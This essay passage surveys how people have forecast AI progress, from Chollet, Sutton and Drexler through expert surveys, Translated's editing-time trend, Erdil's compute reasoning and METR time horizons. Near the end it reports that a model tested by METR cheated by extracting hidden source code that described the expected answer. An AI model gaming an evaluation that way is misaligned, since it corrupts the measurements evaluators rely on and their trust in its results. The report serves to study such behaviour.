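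In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, gave a more precise reason for distrusting narrow success. A program's strength at chess or Go measures one skill, and developers can increase it with more training data or built-in knowledge, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By this standard, AlphaZero's 44 million practice games count against it, because someone who became merely a good player after a few thousand games would have learned far more from each one.

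The argument fits the history of chess programs well, since Deep Blue did not improve machine translation. But it shows only that early success does not guarantee later success, not that a particular line of work leads nowhere. Google's researchers built the Transformer for translation, and although the translation programs of 2017 never learned to do anything else, their design became the basis of models that solve planning problems. Common sense was also less of an obstacle than Dreyfus expected, because language models learned a good deal of it from text.

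Models have also improved on Chollet's own tests. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first ARC collection as nearly saturated. In November 2026 *Continual-ARC* (2026) still called the gap between people and models on the current edition significant, although the newest models already had near-perfect scores. Its stronger criticism is that ARC measures how well a system learns within a single episode, but not whether it can build on what it has learned over a longer period, as an employee does. *PotARCin* raises the related question of whether a model that solves one puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in similar ones.

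Mitchell has since applied the argument to language models, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar kinds, but this is often untrue of AI. In one arithmetic problem, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. The size of the fruit doesn't affect the answer, 190, but several models did much worse when researchers added irrelevant details like this. Newer models may well ignore such details. Still, a forecaster should be careful about inferring a model's other abilities from a test score, even if the same score would be good evidence of a person's.

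### The scaling view

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, and that general methods able to use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, had eventually beaten those programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, a forecaster should pay less attention to what a program can do than to whether its method works on other problems and improves with more computing power.

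The record since 2019 supports this. Researchers used versions of the attention mechanism to translate text, predict protein structures and play grandmaster-level chess without search. OpenAI's models came to rival classical planners in about three years, although the company had not designed them for planning. Somebody who looked only at the products of 2018 would have seen no connection between a translation program and a Go program.

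The main difficulty is that a general method still needs something to learn from, and nobody can practise running a hospital millions of times, the way AlphaZero practised chess. Sutton's argument is a good reason to expect methods to spread, but forecasters also can't use it to work out whether they will reach a given task in two years or thirty.

### Drexler's services

Both views allow that AI could become broadly capable without any single system being general. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in "Reframing Superintelligence", a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected developers to produce a growing range of AI services, each with a limited task. Some services would help to develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted. One of his examples was a translation service, which might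 need very broad knowledge of the world but would only have to produce a translation.

If this is right, we can't infer much about jobs in biology from AlphaFold's inability to plan, because a company could combine AlphaFold with many other services. That inability is more reassuring about loss of control, since no service would need long-term aims of its own.

One objection is that someone or something has to choose the services, put them in order and notice when one has failed. Drexler answered that planning could be another service, which would propose plans for people to choose from. But people are slow and expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to let the planning system act without them.

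Events have partly supported Drexler. The Virtual Lab at Stanford combined several specialised programs to design nanobodies, much as he had described, but a general model decided which programs to use. Developers also found that training one model on many kinds of text and tasks was often better than building a separate system for each. They then gave these models tools and long assignments. The result looks more like a general agent using narrow services than a collection of services without an agent.

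### What experts expected in 2016

The best-known record of AI researchers' expectations is a survey from May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They estimated how likely AI was to be able to do various things by various dates, and the table gives the year by which they thought each achievement had a 50% chance of being possible.

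| Achievement | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Probably 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Still a forecast for the next year in November 2026 |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Probably earlier than 2024 |
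| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Equal the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |

The paper's summary says that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translation by 2024. The question they answered was less demanding, asking when AI would match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text in most popular languages. General models ranked above professional translators in several language pairs in 2024, so machines had probably passed the easier standard before then. The forecast was good, but journalists misreported it when they wrote that experts expected machines to beat professional translators by 2024.

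The researchers' forecasts for text and games were fairly accurate. They expected AI to do laundry much too early and competition mathematics much too late, as one would expect from Moravec's paradox. Their forecasts were probabilities, which allowed for some of this uncertainty. But anyone who trusted their mathematics forecast because their translation forecast had been right would have been wrong by about 25 years.

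### Why all tasks came long before all jobs

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

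These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, at least if "task" includes coordinating the other tasks. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The same gap appeared in later surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. People asked about jobs first considered four specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles more vivid. These respondents may also have thought more about physical work or, despite the instructions, about adoption. Only the question about tasks told people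 to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Planning may be another reason. "Every task" suggests a list of separate assignments with clear beginnings and ends, while "surgeon" suggests somebody who decides what to do and deals with the consequences. The surveys can't test this explanation. In any case, the 77-year gap shows that the researchers did not have a single stable forecast.

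Other details of the questions mattered nearly as much. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents were given dates and estimated the probability of an achievement by each one, while the rest were given probabilities and estimated the dates. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's combined answer was 34 years and the second group's was 17. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they did not know which was more accurate.

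The researchers also seem to have overestimated how hard their own work would be to automate. In 2016 they estimated that machines could replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, with the figure depending on where the respondents had studied. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which job would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were computing and mathematical occupations. Programming and mathematics then became two of the areas in which AI improved fastest.

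### Later surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing all tasks had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but it moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
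|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All jobs, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All jobs, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Even the newer forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics. The 2023 respondents thought it would be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with million-dollar prizes. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, although the survey had specified that the AI had to do it without further human help.

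The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the most recent large forecast, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as human labour.

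The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread because they depend on AGI arriving this century. An 80% chance of its arrival, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, make only

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The experts also put the 75% point at 2065, again assuming AGI arrives, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

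The researchers in 2023 had given an earlier date for a harder achievement, which included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people. The panel included different people and had to predict when its own members would agree that AGI existed, so its later date doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic. When the institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, both groups expected a greater effect than before.

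The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. Its experts predicted that the best model's 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey began to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The best models' 50% horizon reached about a working week in November 2026, so if the 80% horizon was still about a fifth as long, it had already reached about eight hours.

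### A date for "singularity" from editing time

Translated, a translation company in Rome, made a much more specific forecast from its own records. Its translators mostly correct machine translations, and its software records how long they take on each word. The data covered two billion corrections, according to MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022). The Next Web (2023) reports that the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by the start of 2023. The company expected it to reach 1 second in about five years, which is roughly how long it takes to check a translation by an excellent professional. Translated called this point "singularity" and defined it as the time when AI equals human intelligence.

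A fall of 1.5 seconds in about seven and a half years is 0.2 seconds a year, so the remaining second would take five more years, until about 2028. But at that rate editing time would reach zero in 2033, which is impossible because checking a translation always takes some time, so the decline must slow at some point. If editing time instead fell by the same percentage every year, the two measurements would imply a fall of about 7% a year, and the average would reach 1 second in about 2032. If even the best machine translation always needed 1.2 seconds of checking, the average would never reach 1 second.

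Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* makes the same objection. It reports that increasing a model from 7.6 million to 4.7 billion parameters raised an automatic quality score only from 0.49 to 0.6, and concludes that progress would slow down. This was reasonable evidence against linear progress, but it came from one family of models and gave no indication of how good general models would become.

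The trend is useful evidence about Translated's own business, where translators were spending less time on each word. Because the time was measured on paid jobs with real texts, it is in some ways a better measure than BLEU. But easier texts, better editing software or more practice could also have reduced the time, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from the machine translations. It also cannot be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive unless translation requires general intelligence, as people had assumed when they called it "AI-complete".

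Later results count strongly against that assumption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall at WMT in 2024, but a few months later a version of the same model could not reliably run a simulated vending machine. Translated's forecast may have been slightly too late for translation, but translation quality was the wrong measure for predicting when AI would equal human intelligence.

### What happened to translators' jobs

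Translation is also a good test of whether a job disappears when machines can do its main task. The company Translated did not expect the job to disappear, and predicted that requests for professional translation would grow tenfold and demand for machine translation at least a hundredfold. If professionals only corrected machine translations, and each word took half as long, ten times as much text would still require five times as many hours.

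The number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose by almost half between 2008 and 2018, while free machine translation was becoming common. The official figures combine translators with interpreters, whose work is spoken, so they don't show how employment changed for translators alone. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions and found that translators' employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated in 2025 that without it, there would have been about 28,000 more translation jobs.

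Translators' incomes may have fallen before the number of translation jobs did. In early 2024, Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members and other writers and artists. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates general models overtaking specialised translation systems, so it is only weak evidence about 2026.

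The evidence suggests that good machine translation left demand for translators lower than it would otherwise have been and reduced pay for some of their work, but did not quickly eliminate the occupation. The occupation persisted partly because people order more translation when it is cheaper, and partly because translators also do things that WMT does not measure, such as settling terminology with a client and taking responsibility for a contract. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that work in general will follow a similar pattern, with jobs changing radically but no achievement in a laboratory suddenly putting everyone out of work.

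### Extending trends and reasoning about what is missing

Translated extended a trend in something machines could already do. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that this method works badly for abilities machines do not yet have, and gave several examples of failed forecasts. In 2013, Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in advance, which deep learning soon disproved. A few years later, economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, just before models began to write essays and software. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, does not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

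Erdil made a similar criticism of an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts from estimates that language models could help with about 20% of work and would be worth using for 23% of that. It then assumes AI saves 30% of labour costs, which are half of total costs.

- Share of work affected: 20% × 23% ≈ 4.6%
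- Reduction in its cost: 30% × 50% = 15%
- Gain in productivity: 1 / 0.85 − 1 ≈ 17.6%
- Effect on the economy: 4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

Erdil thought this was a reasonable estimate for slightly better versions of 2024 models. But the estimate leaves out everything that AI might learn to do in the next ten years, which could easily matter more.

The alternative is to ask what a task requires, starting from the fact that human brains can do it. Erdil assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person has used around 10^24 operations by age 30, and the largest AI training runs passed that amount in about 2023. Developers lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30.

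Erdil then treats every power of ten between the amount already used and 10^45 as equally likely to be enough to find such a method. If developers had used 10^30 operations, there are 15 powers of ten left. A thousandfold increase by the end of the decade would cover three of them, giving a chance of

3 / 15 = 20%

Starting from 10^26 gives 3 / 19, or about 16%. Erdil halved the 20% in case the reasoning was wrong, and treated the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 as a cautious estimate.

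This calculation shows that human-level AI by 2030 was not absurd. Its exact result is much less informative, since nobody knows whether each power of ten is equally likely. Reasoning about what a task requires has also failed in the past. Bar-Hillel thought that high-quality translation required a universal encyclopedia, and Hofstadter thought that world-class chess required general intelligence. Erdil's version partly avoids their mistake because it does not depend on guessing how a machine would do the task.

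Erdil recommends extending trends for tasks that AI already does fairly well, and reasoning from requirements for those it can't yet do. This is sensible, but planning over long periods falls between the two. Agents can plan over a few days in software, but much less reliably elsewhere.

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's time horizons are the most popular trend for forecasting this kind of planning. Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, about the longest that METR could then measure. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long. The number of doublings needed is

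log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

The date depends on how long each doubling takes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, compares METR's original estimate of seven months with the faster rates it found for newer models.

| Trend | Time per doubling | Time to a working month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |
| Models of 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 13.5 months | Summer 2027 |
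| Models of 2025 only | 3 months | 10 months | Spring 2027 |

So far the faster trends have been more accurate. METR's horizon was about a working week in November, which implies 1.3 doublings since May, or one every four and a half to five months, although METR changed its tasks in between. The post included a guess that progress would slow down in 2026 or 2027.

A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. If its 80% horizon were a fifth as long, reaching a month with 80% reliability would take another 2.3 doublings, which is nine months at the four-month rate and 16 months at the seven-month rate. Some of the post's readers noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons were no longer rising together, and suspected that measurement errors had inflated the 50% figures.

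The trend could slow down or speed up. Developers made rapid progress by spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Once this takes up a large share of their computing budget, they can't keep increasing it so quickly. According to the post's forecast, increasing total computing power at the recent rate would also cost trillions of dollars after 2030. But AI could speed up AI research enough to make the trend steeper, which the post suggests might begin when horizons reach about six months.

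Time-horizon measurements could become unreliable before the trend ends. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a forecaster could get different trends from the same runs.

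Even an accurate trend would apply only to tasks like those in the test, and a month of software work is a poor guide to a month of running a school. The evidence from AI research is mixed. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

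### The disagreement of November 2026

By the end of 2026, informed people disagreed less about what AI could do than about how soon its success in areas with checkable answers would spread. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, argued on 13 November that it would spread very quickly. Patel had until recently thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expected AI to then speed up its own development and match the best experts in every field by 2030.

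This argument does not require current models to be able to do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models still lack basic learning abilities that people use at work, and that it is naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all office work. Patel claims that AI needs to automate only AI research, and that this would produce the missing abilities. This is still a forecast from one area to all the others, but it rests on different reasoning from the kind Dreyfus criticised. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to automate it. Many parts of AI research are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

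Erdil is more cautious about timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion published on 27 November between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, at least ten years after Patel expected AI to match experts in every field.

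Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since full automation may require robots and factories as well as expert-level thinking. But opinions varied widely even among people who knew the same evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slowed development. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a date of 2050 for a less demanding achievement.

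Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027 that will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
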